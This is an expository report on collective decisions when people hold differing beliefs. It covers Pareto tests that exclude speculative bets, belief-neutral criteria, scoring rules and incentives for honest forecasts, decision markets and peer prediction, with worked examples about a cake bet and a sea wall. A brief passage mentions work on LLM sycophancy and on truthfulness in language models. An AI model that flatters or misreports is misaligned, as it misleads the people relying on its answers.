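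The list of states also affects the result. Suppose Alice and Bob add a clause to their bet: if the cake turns out to be blue, the baker will give each of them a whole cake. Neither thinks this is possible. But if they both assigned probabilities of 0.3 to red, 0.3 to green and 0.4 to blue, each would expect 21 from the bet, so the bet passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the states need to be defined with care.

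Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, removes this loophole by requiring the shared belief to keep every probability on which people already agree. Alice and Bob agree that a blue cake has a probability of zero, so their bet fails again. In Qu's example, two people bet on whether a pillow contains feathers or polyester, and have to cut it open to find out. Each is 80% sure of winning $10, and the loser will be $100 worse off after paying for the pillow. They also agree on a 10% chance that the pillow is valuable goose down, in which case each would gain $30. Each therefore expects to gain $1. A shared belief that made goose down 70% likely could support the bet, but at the agreed 10%, the pair would expect to lose $75 between them.

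The disagreement is about whether shared opinions deserve protection. Qu argues that only conflict between people's beliefs justifies interfering with them, so there is no reason to interfere with beliefs they share. Gilboa and colleagues reply that when people's beliefs conflict, at least one person is wrong, and it is hard to rule out that everyone is. Both arguments are reasonable, but the loophole is the greater risk for an assistant, because anyone who drafts a plan can add an unlikely event to it.

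### Agreement under each person's belief

Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test, *unanimity Pareto dominance*. Everyone must prefer the plan under their own belief and under each of the others' beliefs. They compare this to a father who asks his daughter whether she would advise the other person to accept the trade. If she wouldn't, she is taking advantage of what she considers the other person's mistake.

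Agnes and Barry's deal passes because both of them gain whether the chance of success is 90% or 30%. Suppose instead that the entrepreneur also had to work 16 hours a day for three years, which she regards as a $2 million cost. Her half of the profit would be $4.5 million, so the deal is worthwhile for her only if the chance of success is above 44%. She thinks it is 90% and accepts. The deal passes the no-betting test because a shared belief of 90% would support it, but it fails the stricter test because the investor, who puts the chance at 30%, thinks she is making a mistake.

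The stricter test protects people from partners who expect them to lose. But the assistant now has to know everyone's beliefs and turn down some ventures that only an optimist would undertake.

### The belief-neutral criterion

The tests so far only remove some of the agreements that the ordinary Pareto principle would count, so they can't help when one person objects, as Ben does to the wall. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a different criterion for a planner who thinks people's beliefs may be distorted but doesn't know whose belief is correct. The planner considers every weighted average of those beliefs and accepts only conclusions that hold under all of them.

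One form of this *belief-neutral criterion* uses fixed weights for people's utilities. If the three landowners count equally and the probability of a flood is p, the group's expected gain from the wall is

$$90p - 30(1 - p) = 120p - 30$$

This is +30 at Ana's probability of 0.5 and −18 at Ben and Chen's probability of 0.1. It changes sign at 0.25, between these two probabilities, so the criterion is inconclusive about the wall.

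Another form of the rule does not require weighing people's utilities against each other. A plan is inefficient if, under every one of the averaged beliefs, some alternative would help at least one person and harm nobody, though the alternative may differ from one belief to the next. The bet on the cake is inefficient if the robot can also use random draws. At a shared belief of 0.5, the bet is worth 15 to each owner and an even split is worth 20. At 0.9, the earlier 70–30 draw between a whole cake for Alice and an even split doubles Bob's expected utility without lowering Alice's. A similar draw beats the bet at every other belief between 0.1 and 0.9.

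This form doesn't help decide about the wall either. At any flood probability except 0.25, switching from one option to the other would hurt someone, and at 0.25 everyone is indifferent. Both options therefore count as efficient.

### Groups that hold a range of beliefs

A group that follows the fixed-weights form of the criterion acts as if it had a range of beliefs and preferred one plan to another only if the first did better under every belief in the range. Much recent theory is about how this range should depend on the members' beliefs, when the members may have ranges of their own.

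Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, set out two theorems from Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon (2016). The first is the earlier result that, under the full ex ante Pareto principle, the group's range must lie within the overlap of the ranges of everyone it counts. This holds because some plans affect only one person. Suppose Ana puts the probability of a flood between 0.3 and 0.6, and a plan that affects only her would gain her 30 in a flood and lose her 10 otherwise. The plan is worthwhile if the probability of a flood is above 0.25, so she is sure she wants it. If the group's range included 0.2, the group could not agree with her.

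The second theorem applies the Pareto principle only to plans whose outcomes everyone ranks the same way. The group's utility is still a weighted sum, but the group's range of beliefs can be any part of the span from the lowest individual belief to the highest, which is 0.1 to 0.5 for the landowners. Keeping the whole span gives the belief-neutral criterion, and keeping a single point gives the second rule.

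*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies how a planner who fears that everyone's beliefs are distorted should choose among those beliefs. According to Nakamura, the planner first combines people's preferences, essentially by Danan and colleagues' theorems, and then selects a set of probabilities to use.

Nakamura's own theorem concerns people who make an allowance c(p) for each probability p. They accept one plan over another if, for every p, the plan's expected utility falls short by no more than c(p). The allowance is zero for the beliefs they find most plausible and larger for those they take less seriously. Nakamura proves that under the Pareto principle, the group's allowance for each p must be at least as large as each person's allowance multiplied by that person's weight. The group's allowance must be zero for some p, so everyone with a positive weight must also have an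 allowance of zero for that p. These people must therefore share a most plausible belief.

Even a tiny difference therefore brings back the impossibility, for example if Ana finds 0.30 most plausible and Ben finds 0.31. Nakamura leaves open whether some reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle would help. Restricting the principle to plans whose outcomes everyone ranks alike doesn't work as neatly here, because the size of a person's allowance depends on the scale used for their utility.

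### People who reserve judgment

Someone with a range of beliefs often can't say which of two plans is better. The Pareto principle applies only when everyone has a preference, so it gives no guidance in these cases. Kurata and Nakamura study a principle that can still apply. If nobody judges one plan to be at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either.

This principle leads to a stronger impossibility, even though it sounds modest. In one example, two politicians consider a reform whose effects depend on which of two states occurs. In state A it is worth 30 to one politician and −70 to the other, and in state B these values are reversed. Both think the probability of A could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.8 the reform has an expected value of +10 for the politician who gains in state A, and at 0.2 it has the same expected value for the other. So neither will say that keeping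 the present policy is at least as good as the reform, and the principle forbids the group to say so. But the reform has a total value of −40 in both states, so any group that weights the two politicians equally must say that keeping the present policy is at least as good.

The politicians have the same range of beliefs, but each doubts the present policy because of a different part of that range, so their shared hesitation is spurious unanimity. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if utilities are independent, a group that follows this principle can count the values of more than one person only if those people all share one precise belief.

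The principle causes no such trouble when it covers only plans whose outcomes everyone ranks alike, and it then limits how much of the span the group may discard. Suppose Ana and Ben value the wall identically, and it is worth building only if the probability is above 0.25. Ana's range is 0.2 to 0.5 and Ben's is 0.05 to 0.15, so neither is sure that the wall is worth building. A group that adopted 0.5 as its only belief would build it anyway, and Danan and colleagues' theorem would allow that. Under Kurata and Nakamura's condition, for each pair of beliefs, one from Ana's range and one from Ben's, the group's range must include a probability between them. The pair 0.2 and 0.15 means that the group's range must include a probability from 0.15 to 0.2, so the group can't be sure that the wall is worth building either. But the condition doesn't narrow the choice when each person has one precise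 belief, because every point between those beliefs already meets it.

Hesitation about values is easier to respect. In Kurata and Nakamura (2026), *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, people know the odds but are unsure of their own tastes, so each has several possible utility functions. The group can follow the same principle without ignoring anyone if everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way under all of their utility functions. Then, for every way of picking one utility function from each person, the group must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked. The group may therefore have many utility functions and be very indecisive.

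### Several decisions in a row

An assistant that uses the no-betting test repeatedly can approve each step towards a plan that it would reject as a whole. Gayer and colleagues give an example with two people, each certain of a different state. The table shows each person's utility in the two states, labelled flood and dry.

| | Person 1, flood | Person 1, dry | Person 2, flood | Person 2, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
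| Now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Plan B | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Person 1 is certain of a flood and person 2 is certain of dry weather, so both prefer A to the present situation and B to A. A shared flood probability between 1/3 and 2/5 supports the move to A, and one between 3/5 and 2/3 supports the move from A to B. But no shared belief supports moving directly from the present situation to B, which is a bet of 4 on the weather.

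This can't happen if every step only moves existing money between people who start with sure amounts, because the first step would be a bet and would fail. But plan A also changes the total, as a sea wall does. The assistant should therefore compare each new plan with the original situation as well as with the latest one. The unanimity test and the fixed-weights form of the belief-neutral criterion don't have this problem, because both hold the set of beliefs fixed. If each step is an improvement under all of those beliefs, the whole sequence is too.

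### Refusing a bet that people want

When Alice and Bob ask for the bet and the assistant declines, it overrides two adults who understand what they are doing. Gilboa and colleagues take no position on what the law should allow. They accept that someone could defend people's right to act on their own beliefs as well as their tastes, but can't imagine the same defence for an institution that manages other people's money. A pension fund shouldn't use unusually hopeful beliefs, adopted on its members' behalf, to justify accepting half the market's return.

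Some people may also enjoy betting. Gayer and colleagues observe that such people should be equally happy to bet on a fair coin, so the assistant can use a coin toss to check for this motive. Suppose the excitement of a bet is worth e to each owner. Tossing a coin for the whole cake is then worth 15 + e, which beats an even split if e is above 5. The bet on the colour passes the no-betting test under exactly the same condition. So if Alice and Bob would both toss a coin for the cake, the assistant has no reason to refuse them the bet on its colour.

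If they wouldn't, the assistant can still decline without stopping them from betting. It can split the cake, and they can wager their halves with each other. This is harder when the bet is on something only the assistant controls, such as how it will behave in ten years.

### When there is no verdict

None of these criteria settles what the assistant should do about the actual sea wall, where Ben is opposed and the beliefs fall on both sides of 0.25. Doing nothing amounts to choosing not to build. The starting point also matters in the cake example. The no-betting test doesn't support switching from splitting cakes to the bet, but if the robot is already carrying out the bet, the test doesn't support switching back either, because both owners still prefer the bet.

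The assistant can first look for evidence that would move all the landowners' probabilities to the same side of 0.25. Suppose it can consult the forecasting service from the pooling example. A warning again raises Ana's probability of a flood to 0.8 and the others' to 0.31, so the group's expected gain lies between +7 and +66, and the fixed-weights criterion supports the wall. Without a warning, the probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.03, the gain lies between about −27 and −6, and the criterion rejects the wall. Either result would settle the question, so the service is worth paying for even though the landowners would still disagree about the chance of a flood.

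The assistant can also change the plan. Suppose Ana agrees to pay Chen 35 if there is a flood and to pay Ben 21 if there isn't, and Ben agrees to pay Ana 40 if there is a flood.

| | Wall and payments, if it floods | Wall and payments, if it stays dry | Expected value by own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +65 | −41 | +12 |
| Ben | +20 | +1 | +2.9 |
| Chen | +5 | +10 | +9.5 |

Everyone now wants the wall. Ben and Chen gain whatever happens, and Ana can expect to gain if the probability of a flood is above 0.39. The plan passes the no-betting test because a shared belief of 0.5 would support it. It fails the unanimity test because at Ben's probability of 0.1, Ana should expect to lose about 30. She has taken on all the risk because she is the one who expects a flood. Whether the assistant should arrange this depends on whether she can bear a loss of 41.

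If the assistant can neither get more evidence nor change the plan, it needs a rule for choosing within the range. Danan and colleagues propose scoring each plan by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected value. For the wall, these values are −18 and +30, so the group builds if the lowest value gets less than 62.5% of the weight. A very cautious group that looks only at the lowest value doesn't build.

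The assistant must apply such a rule to people's actual welfare, not to gains measured from one of the options. If the landowners had listed their figures relative to building the wall, building would have had a value of 0 and not building a lowest value of −30, so the same cautious group would have built. The second rule doesn't depend on the starting point, so the assistant could instead use a pooled belief to decide the cases that the third rule leaves open. It should choose the method before it knows which option the method will select.

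## Getting honest reports of beliefs from people with a stake

An assistant that pools beliefs needs to know the probability each landowner assigns to a flood. Charging people for their influence gives Ana a reason to report what the wall is worth to her, but not to report how much of that figure comes from her forecast. Unlike statements of value, though, forecasts can be checked against what happens, so the assistant can record them and later pay people according to how well they predicted whether a flood would come.

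### Paying for accuracy

A *scoring rule* is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the probability they reported and what then happened. It is *proper* if no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every dishonest report has a lower one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying an expert $5 whatever they forecast is proper, so a useful rule has to be strictly proper.

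The most popular one is the *quadratic* or *Brier rule*. Suppose Ana reports a flood probability of r. The assistant starts from a fixed payment and deducts $b(1-r)^2$ if there is a flood and $br^2$ if it stays dry, where b sets the size of the stakes. If she really believes the probability is p, she expects to lose

$$b\,[\,p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2\,] = b(r-p)^2 + b\,p(1-p)$$

Her report doesn't affect the last term. So reporting $r$ when she believes $p$ lowers her expected score by $b(r-p)^2$, and honesty is best if she cares only about the score. If $b$ is 100 and her actual belief is 0.5, reporting 0.9 lowers her expected score by 16, but reporting 0.6 lowers it by only 1.

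*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the general recipe for such rules. It starts with a curve that bends upwards over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Reporting r selects the straight line that touches the curve at r. The forecaster gets the line's height at 1 if there is a flood and its height at 0 if there isn't, so if they believe the probability of a flood is p, their expected payment is the line's height at p. Every such line lies below the curve except where it touches it, so the line that touches at p is the highest there, and reporting p gives the highest expected payment. On a smooth curve, the lines for reports near p are almost as high at p, which is why small lies reduce the expected payment so little.

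### What a stake does to the report

Ana also cares whether the group builds the wall. Under the pooled rule, the assistant builds it once the average belief passes 0.25. With honest reports the average is 0.233, so the assistant doesn't build it. If the others stay honest, Ana needs to report only a little over 0.55 to get the wall built.

The following calculation is new to this report and uses the sea-wall numbers, which are in thousands of dollars. The wall is worth 20 to Ana, and the lie costs her 0.05² × b, or 0.0025b, so b must reach about 8,000 to deter her. The assistant would have to threaten a landowner with a loss of up to $8 million for a bad forecast, to protect a decision worth $20,000 to her.

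Chen could do the same by reporting a little over 0.15 instead of 0.1. This lie would cost him 0.0025b too, but the wall is worth only 6 to him, so a b of 2,400 would deter him.

In general, b must be at least what the decision is worth to the liar, divided by the square of the change in their report. The table varies Ben's and Chen's beliefs and keeps Ana's at 0.5.

| Honest average | Report that gets Ana the wall | b needed to deter her |
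|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | just over 0.65 | about 890 |
| 0.233 | just over 0.55 | about 8,000 |
| 0.245 | just over 0.515 | about 89,000 |

Groups close to the threshold are therefore the most vulnerable to misreports. Alice's misreport about the cake worked for a similar reason, since a modest change in her claim was enough to change the robot's decision.

Lies do the least damage in the same cases. Boutilier observes that a decision-maker is indifferent between two options at the boundary between them, so a lie that tips a close decision does little harm. If b is 2,000, nobody with a stake of 20 would move their report by more than 0.1. One such lie moves the average by at most 0.033, and the group loses at most 4, judged by the honest average. The assistant may prefer accepting that loss to threatening people with ruin.

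One person also has less influence on the average in a larger group. With thirty landowners in the same proportions, Ana could not raise the average above 0.25 even by reporting 1. But the ten who share her belief could still do so if each raised their report by a little over 0.05.

### Taking the stake away

Boutilier proposes removing an expert's reason to lie rather than outweighing it. In his example, a mayor uses a rain forecast to choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor should pay the forecaster an ordinary score for the forecast, minus whatever the chosen venue turns out to be worth to the forecaster. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for an expert with a known stake has this form.

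If the group builds, Ana therefore pays the assistant 60 in a flood and receives 20 if it stays dry. The wall is then worth nothing to her in either state, so any positive b makes honesty her best choice.

The assistant has to know those two figures. Boutilier shows that if the assistant knows only a range for each value, and always uses, say, the bottom of the range, the forecaster can gain no more than the width of the range by lying. If the assistant knows Ana's values to within 2, it can deter her from lying with a b of 800 instead of 8,000. But it can't rely on asking her for them, because she would pay less by understating what the wall saves her in a flood. It needs other evidence, such as a surveyor's valuation.

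It can also choose a scoring rule whose curve bends most sharply near the threshold, as Boutilier suggests, to limit lies that could change the decision. An extreme version would require anyone who reports more than 0.55 to take a bet that wins $180,000 in a flood and loses $220,000 otherwise. At her true belief of 0.5, Ana expects to lose $20,000 on this bet, which cancels her gain from the wall, and she never risks more than $220,000. But if her true belief were 0.54, the bet would have to be almost six times as large to cancel her gain.

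Ana may also refuse to take part. If she thinks the group will build without her forecast, she expects to get 20 by staying silent. To ensure that she takes part, whatever she thinks the group would do without her, the assistant has to promise her at least as much as she expects to get from her favourite decision. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers to consult experts whose interests match their own or whose stake is small, unless they can order the expert to give a forecast.

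The standard methods for getting honest reports of beliefs best suit someone with no stake in the event, such as a hydrologist from another town. Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, notes that the literature on scoring rules is about experts with no stake in the event they forecast, whereas members of a group usually have one.

### Separating belief from the value of money

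A scoring rule can fail to elicit an honest report even when the report has no influence on the decision. Suppose a dollar would be worth three times as much to Ana after a flood, because she would have repairs to pay for. Under the quadratic rule, she does best to report three times the odds she believes, so if she thinks the probability of a flood is 0.5, she reports 0.75. Dreading a flood would not have this effect unless it changed how much she valued an extra dollar.

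*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She may think there is a 10% chance that he stays paralysed and value money equally either way, or she may think the chance is 25% and value money three times as much if he recovers. Her other choices can't show which is true, because they too depend on both her beliefs and how much she values money in each case.

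Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999) offers a way round this. According to Tsakas, the method requires a limit on the utility a person can get in each state. Even then, its estimate of the person's belief becomes exact only as the payments grow without limit, so the experimenter must either pay enormous sums or ask people what they would do if the sums were real. Jaffray and Karni (1999) proposed another method, which measures any hidden gains or losses a person has in each state and then corrects for them. It works when those gains and losses are like money, such as a payout from a second insurance policy, but not when the person cares about the state itself.

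Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something else, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo in a trial. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got. The experimenter can ask her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and score that answer only if he does recover. A dollar has a single value to her in that state, so her stake no longer distorts her answer. The experimenter asks the same question for the case where he stays paralysed.

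Say she answers 0.8 and 0.4. He has an even chance of getting the drug or the placebo, so her answers must average to 0.5 when weighted by her probabilities that he does and doesn't recover. This means she puts his overall chance of recovery at 0.25. She therefore thinks there is a 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 chance that he gets the placebo and recovers, which makes his chance of recovery without the drug 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%.

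For the landowners, the proxy might be whether the sea temperature this spring was above its long-run median. If everyone agrees that the overall probability of this is 0.5, and Ben says it is 0.7 given a flood and 0.48 given dry weather, he must put the chance of a flood at about 0.09. But if he says 0.45 instead of 0.48, the inferred chance rises to 0.2. A weak proxy magnifies small errors, so the assistant needs one closely linked to floods. Using a proxy also doesn't remove Ana's interest in the wall. If she knows how the assistant will use her answers, she can adjust them to raise the inferred chance of a flood.

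### Caution, hedging and what people do in experiments

Under the quadratic rule, someone who dislikes risk will report a probability closer to 0.5 than their true belief, because a report of exactly 0.5 brings the same payment whatever happens. A landowner whose house might flood may also *hedge* by overstating the chance of a flood, so that they are paid more if it floods, when they most need the money.

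Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* presents a payment rule designed to remove the effect of risk aversion. The forecaster's error is measured by a formula such as the quadratic one. If the error is smaller than a number drawn at random, the forecaster wins a fixed prize. Otherwise, they get a smaller prize or nothing. Because there are only two possible payments, even a very cautious person wants the best chance of the larger one, and an honest report provides it. But if the prize would be worth more to people after a flood, they again have a reason to overstate the chance of a flood.

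Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. They told students the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, and then asked them to report that chance. A student who reported q won $8 with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the urn was red and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. Each version of the experiment had about 60 students, and the experimenters told all of them that an accurate report gave them the best chance of the prize.

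| What students saw about the payments | False reports, all cases | False reports when the true chance wasn't 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives made them less honest. When students saw the incentives without a calculator and the true chance was not 0.5, more than half of their false reports lay between the true chance and 0.5. In another version, students learned the incentives gradually from feedback, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

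Small lies barely reduce the chance of winning, which helps to explain this. A student who knows that the chance of red is 0.8 wins 84% of the time by reporting it and 83% of the time by reporting 0.7. The lie also raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn turns out to be blue, which may seem worth the small overall loss. One student reported 50% because that gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre.

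A bias of this kind could determine whether the sea wall is built, even if nobody meant to influence the decision. If Ben and Chen each reported 0.15 instead of 0.1, the average would rise to 0.267 and the group would build the wall.

Online studies also suggest that an elaborate payment rule may not be worth the trouble. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and another complex method with asking people without rewarding accuracy. The methods with better theoretical properties didn't always produce better data. But in another online experiment, Burdea found that less-educated participants were more accurate with complex incentives, perhaps because the incentives made them think harder. The quality of the answers seemed to depend more on effort and on understanding the task than on whether the rule formally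 removed the incentive to lie.

These results don't show that an assistant can do without incentives when people have a stake, because the students had nothing to gain from persuading anyone that the urn was red. An assistant could tell the landowners that accuracy pays without showing them the formula, as in the most successful version of the experiment, but a landowner with $20,000 at stake would probably ask to see it.

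### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Forecasts can also come from a market. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999 and later proposed a form of government based on them, called *futarchy*. Its slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters and their representatives would decide how to measure welfare, and markets would forecast that measure with and without each proposed policy. The government would adopt a policy if forecast welfare was higher with it than without it.

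For the landowners, the agreed measure might be their total gain. One market would forecast it assuming they build the wall, and another assuming they don't. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, each trader in turn may change the current forecast, and the market pays them according to how much their change improved the forecast's score. Once the group decides, the market for the rejected option closes and its bets are void, because nobody will see what that option would have led to.

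That lets people lie about the rejected option without penalty. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market forecast of making a profit. The forecasts are currently 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. If she instead reports 1/3 for solar and falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. She expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the market voids her false claim about wind. The company then makes the investment she considers worse.

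Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to notice this problem. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that traders may have a reason to lie under any scoring rule when the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that the decision-maker can make honesty strictly best only by giving every option some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company follows the market 95% of the time, takes the other option 5% of the time, and divides each score by the probability of the option it took. Scores on the unlikely option are then multiplied by 20, and each forecast has the same expected score whether or not the market favours that option. The trader expects 2/9 from correcting the solar forecast even if she is honest about wind, and claiming that wind has no chance would now cost her 0.32.

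This method requires the company to actually make what it considers the worse investment one time in 20. It can do so less often, but the payments then grow. If it goes against the market only once in 1,000 decisions, it has to multiply the score by 1,000 when it does. Landowners deciding on a single sea wall may find it absurd to act against their own best forecast because of a random number.

Randomising also works only if traders care about nothing but their scores on the current forecast. A trader who can trade again later may mislead the others now and profit by correcting them afterwards. A trader may also care about the decision itself. If Ana can raise the chance of the wall from 5% to 95%, that is worth 18 to her, almost as much as deciding the matter outright.

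The landowners can avoid part of the problem by asking about events the wall doesn't affect, such as whether the sea rises. They will learn the outcome whichever option they choose, so the assistant can score every forecast. Only questions about the wall's effects, such as how much damage the diverted water would do, need conditional bets.

The assistant could instead ask one outside adviser which option to choose and pay that adviser a share of the group's gains. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker who maximises expected value can get an honest recommendation this way without randomising. But the recommendation doesn't include the probabilities behind it, so the other landowners can't check the reasoning or combine it with their own beliefs.

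### Questions that nobody will ever settle

Some questions never get an answer that can be used to score a forecast. Suppose Ana and Ben each visit a similar wall along the coast and judge whether it has spoiled the beach. The assistant can't check either judgement against a fact, but it can compare the two.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a method called *peer prediction*, which *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises. The method pays people according to how well their report predicts that of a randomly chosen peer. Suppose everyone, including the assistant, agrees that if one visitor thinks the beach is spoiled, the other thinks so too with probability 0.8, and if one thinks it is fine, the other thinks it is spoiled with probability 0.3. The assistant turns Ana's report into one of these two forecasts and scores it against Ben's report. If she thinks the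 beach is spoiled, an honest report gives the right forecast, 0.8, while a false one gives 0.3 and costs her 0.5² × b, or a quarter of b. So Ana does best by reporting honestly if Ben does too.

The method relies on people sharing a prior. If Ana thinks the beach is fine but expects Ben to call it spoiled with probability 0.6, she will say "spoiled", because 0.8 is closer to 0.6 than 0.3 is. Their judgements must also be related. Otherwise, her judgement wouldn't help predict his, and she would have no reason to report it.

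Even if both conditions hold, Ana and Ben may do better by lying together. If both always say "spoiled", the assistant's forecast of 0.8 is nearly right every time and each loses only 0.04b, compared with 0.18b on average if both are honest.

A related method, the *peer truth serum*, pays people for agreeing with a peer, and pays more when their shared answer is rare. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) identifies a weakness in this method. In the same example, 60% of visitors think the beach is spoiled, so agreeing on "spoiled" pays 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 and agreeing on "fine" pays 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. Someone who always says "fine" earns 1 on average, compared with 1.5 for honesty, but has a 40% chance of the top payment instead of 28%, so a person who cares mostly about the top payment would lie.

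Researchers have also applied peer prediction to language models, whose answers people may be unable to check. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model gets a higher score if its answer helps another model predict what the rest will answer. The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain by being dishonest if the others are honest. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) adapts peer prediction to markets by scoring each trader's forecast against a reference trader's forecast instead of an outcome.

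Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, does not require the designer to know the prior. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. They earn one score for the accuracy of their prediction and another for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a town's residents say that a wall would distress them, but the typical prediction was 20%. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about +0.41. The other answer, which 70% gave against a predicted 80%, scores about −0.13.

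This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone the wall would distress expects distress to be more common than the rest of the town does, and so expects that answer to be surprisingly common. The argument still assumes that everyone started with the same prior and differs only in what they have learned since.

The method also needs many people. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that Prelec's score is defined for an unlimited population, and that Jens Witkowski and David Parkes found a case with three respondents in which honesty is no longer an equilibrium. They then designed a version for small groups. Three landowners could use that version, but one who cared enough about the wall would still have a reason to lie, because the score lost by lying is no more likely to outweigh their stake than it was with the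 flood.

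## Rules that stay honest when values and beliefs are reported together

Paying Ana enough to forecast honestly could cost far more than the decision is worth. Bahel and Sprumont ask which rules are strategyproof without payments. In the rules they study, each person reports a utility for every outcome and a probability for every state, and the rule picks an act.

They add one requirement, *unanimity*, under which the rule must choose an available act if it is everyone's favourite. This is much weaker than efficiency, since it has no effect when people have different favourites. In their main model every act is available, so the group can choose any outcome in any state, just as the robot could divide the cake in any way after seeing its colour.

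### Why the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves room

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would make every such rule dictatorial if people could rank acts in any order, but people who maximise expected utility can't. In the example of Ann and Bob, who had to choose an airport site before a two-horse race, (a, b) means building at a if horse 1 wins and at b if horse 2 wins. With three possible sites there are nine acts, which can be ordered in 362,880 ways. But nobody can rank (a, b) first, because someone who likes a best prefers (a, a) and someone who likes b best prefers (b, b). The theorem's proof requires that any option can be moved to the top of anyone's ranking, so it doesn't work here.

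### Sharing out control of the states

Bahel and Sprumont's first theorem describes every strategyproof and unanimous rule when there are at least three outcomes. Any such rule assigns each state to a person and selects that person's favourite outcome in that state. The assignment may depend on the probabilities people report, but not on their utilities.

The rule can assign control in only three basic ways. In the table, Ann's favourite site is a, Bob's is b, and each values the other's favourite at 0.4. Ann thinks horse 1 has a 0.3 chance of winning. The last two columns show the chosen act and what each person expects from it, for two beliefs that Bob might hold.

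| Assignment rule | Who controls which state | Bob puts horse 1 at 0.8 | Bob puts horse 1 at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Ann if horse 1 wins, Bob if horse 2 wins | (a, b): Ann 0.58, Bob 0.52 | (a, b): Ann 0.58, Bob 0.82 |
| Bilaterally dictatorial | Ann takes the state she thinks likelier, Bob the other | (b, a): Ann 0.82, Bob 0.88 | (b, a): Ann 0.82, Bob 0.58 |
| Bilaterally consensual | as in the constant rule, but they swap if each thinks the other's state likelier | (b, a): Ann 0.82, Bob 0.88 | (a, b): Ann 0.58, Bob 0.82 |

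Under all three rules, nobody can gain by naming a false favourite, because doing so only changes the outcome in the states that person controls, where it replaces their favourite with something they like less.

Neither Ann nor Bob can gain by lying about the horses either. The constant rule ignores both people's beliefs, and the dictatorial rule ignores Bob's. If Ann lied under the dictatorial rule, she would control the state she thinks less likely, and her chance of getting a would fall from 0.7 to 0.3. Under the consensual rule, Ann can block a swap by claiming that horse 1 is more likely to win, but she wants the swap. If she really thought horse 1 was more likely to win, she would want to keep her state, and by lying she could only help bring about a swap she doesn't want. The same is true for Bob.

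With more states, the designer can divide them into fixed groups and use a different method and a different pair of people for each group. Suppose there are four horses and a third councillor, Chuck. Ann could choose between the states for horses 1 and 2, with Bob getting the other, while Bob and Chuck could each start with one of the states for horses 3 and 4 and be allowed to swap. Expected utility is a sum over states, so a report about one group of states doesn't change what anyone can get from the other group, and honesty remains best.

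In any one state, the outcome can depend on the preferences of at most two people. Bahel and Sprumont show what goes wrong otherwise with an example involving three horses. Ann names the horse she thinks is most likely to win and controls the state in which it does. Bob controls the state for the next horse in numerical order, and Chuck the one after that, with horse 1 following horse 3. Ann gives horses 1, 2 and 3 chances of 0.52, 0.12 and 0.36. Bob shares her favourite site, and Chuck's favourite is worth nothing to her. If she honestly names horse 1, she and Bob control the states for horses 1 and 2, and her expected value is 0.64. If she names horse 3 instead, they control the states for horses 3 and 1, and her expected value rises to 0.88, so she gains by misreporting her beliefs.

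### What an honest rule can't choose

Suppose Ann values site a at 1, site b at 0.99 and site c at 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.99 and 1. Site b is an obvious compromise, but it is neither person's favourite, so no strategyproof and unanimous rule can choose it in either state.

Adding the compromise to the constant rule would give people a reason to lie, just as adding one to a coin toss did. If Ann's real favourite were b, she could claim to like a slightly more than b. Then b would look like a compromise, and the assistant would choose it in both states instead of only one.

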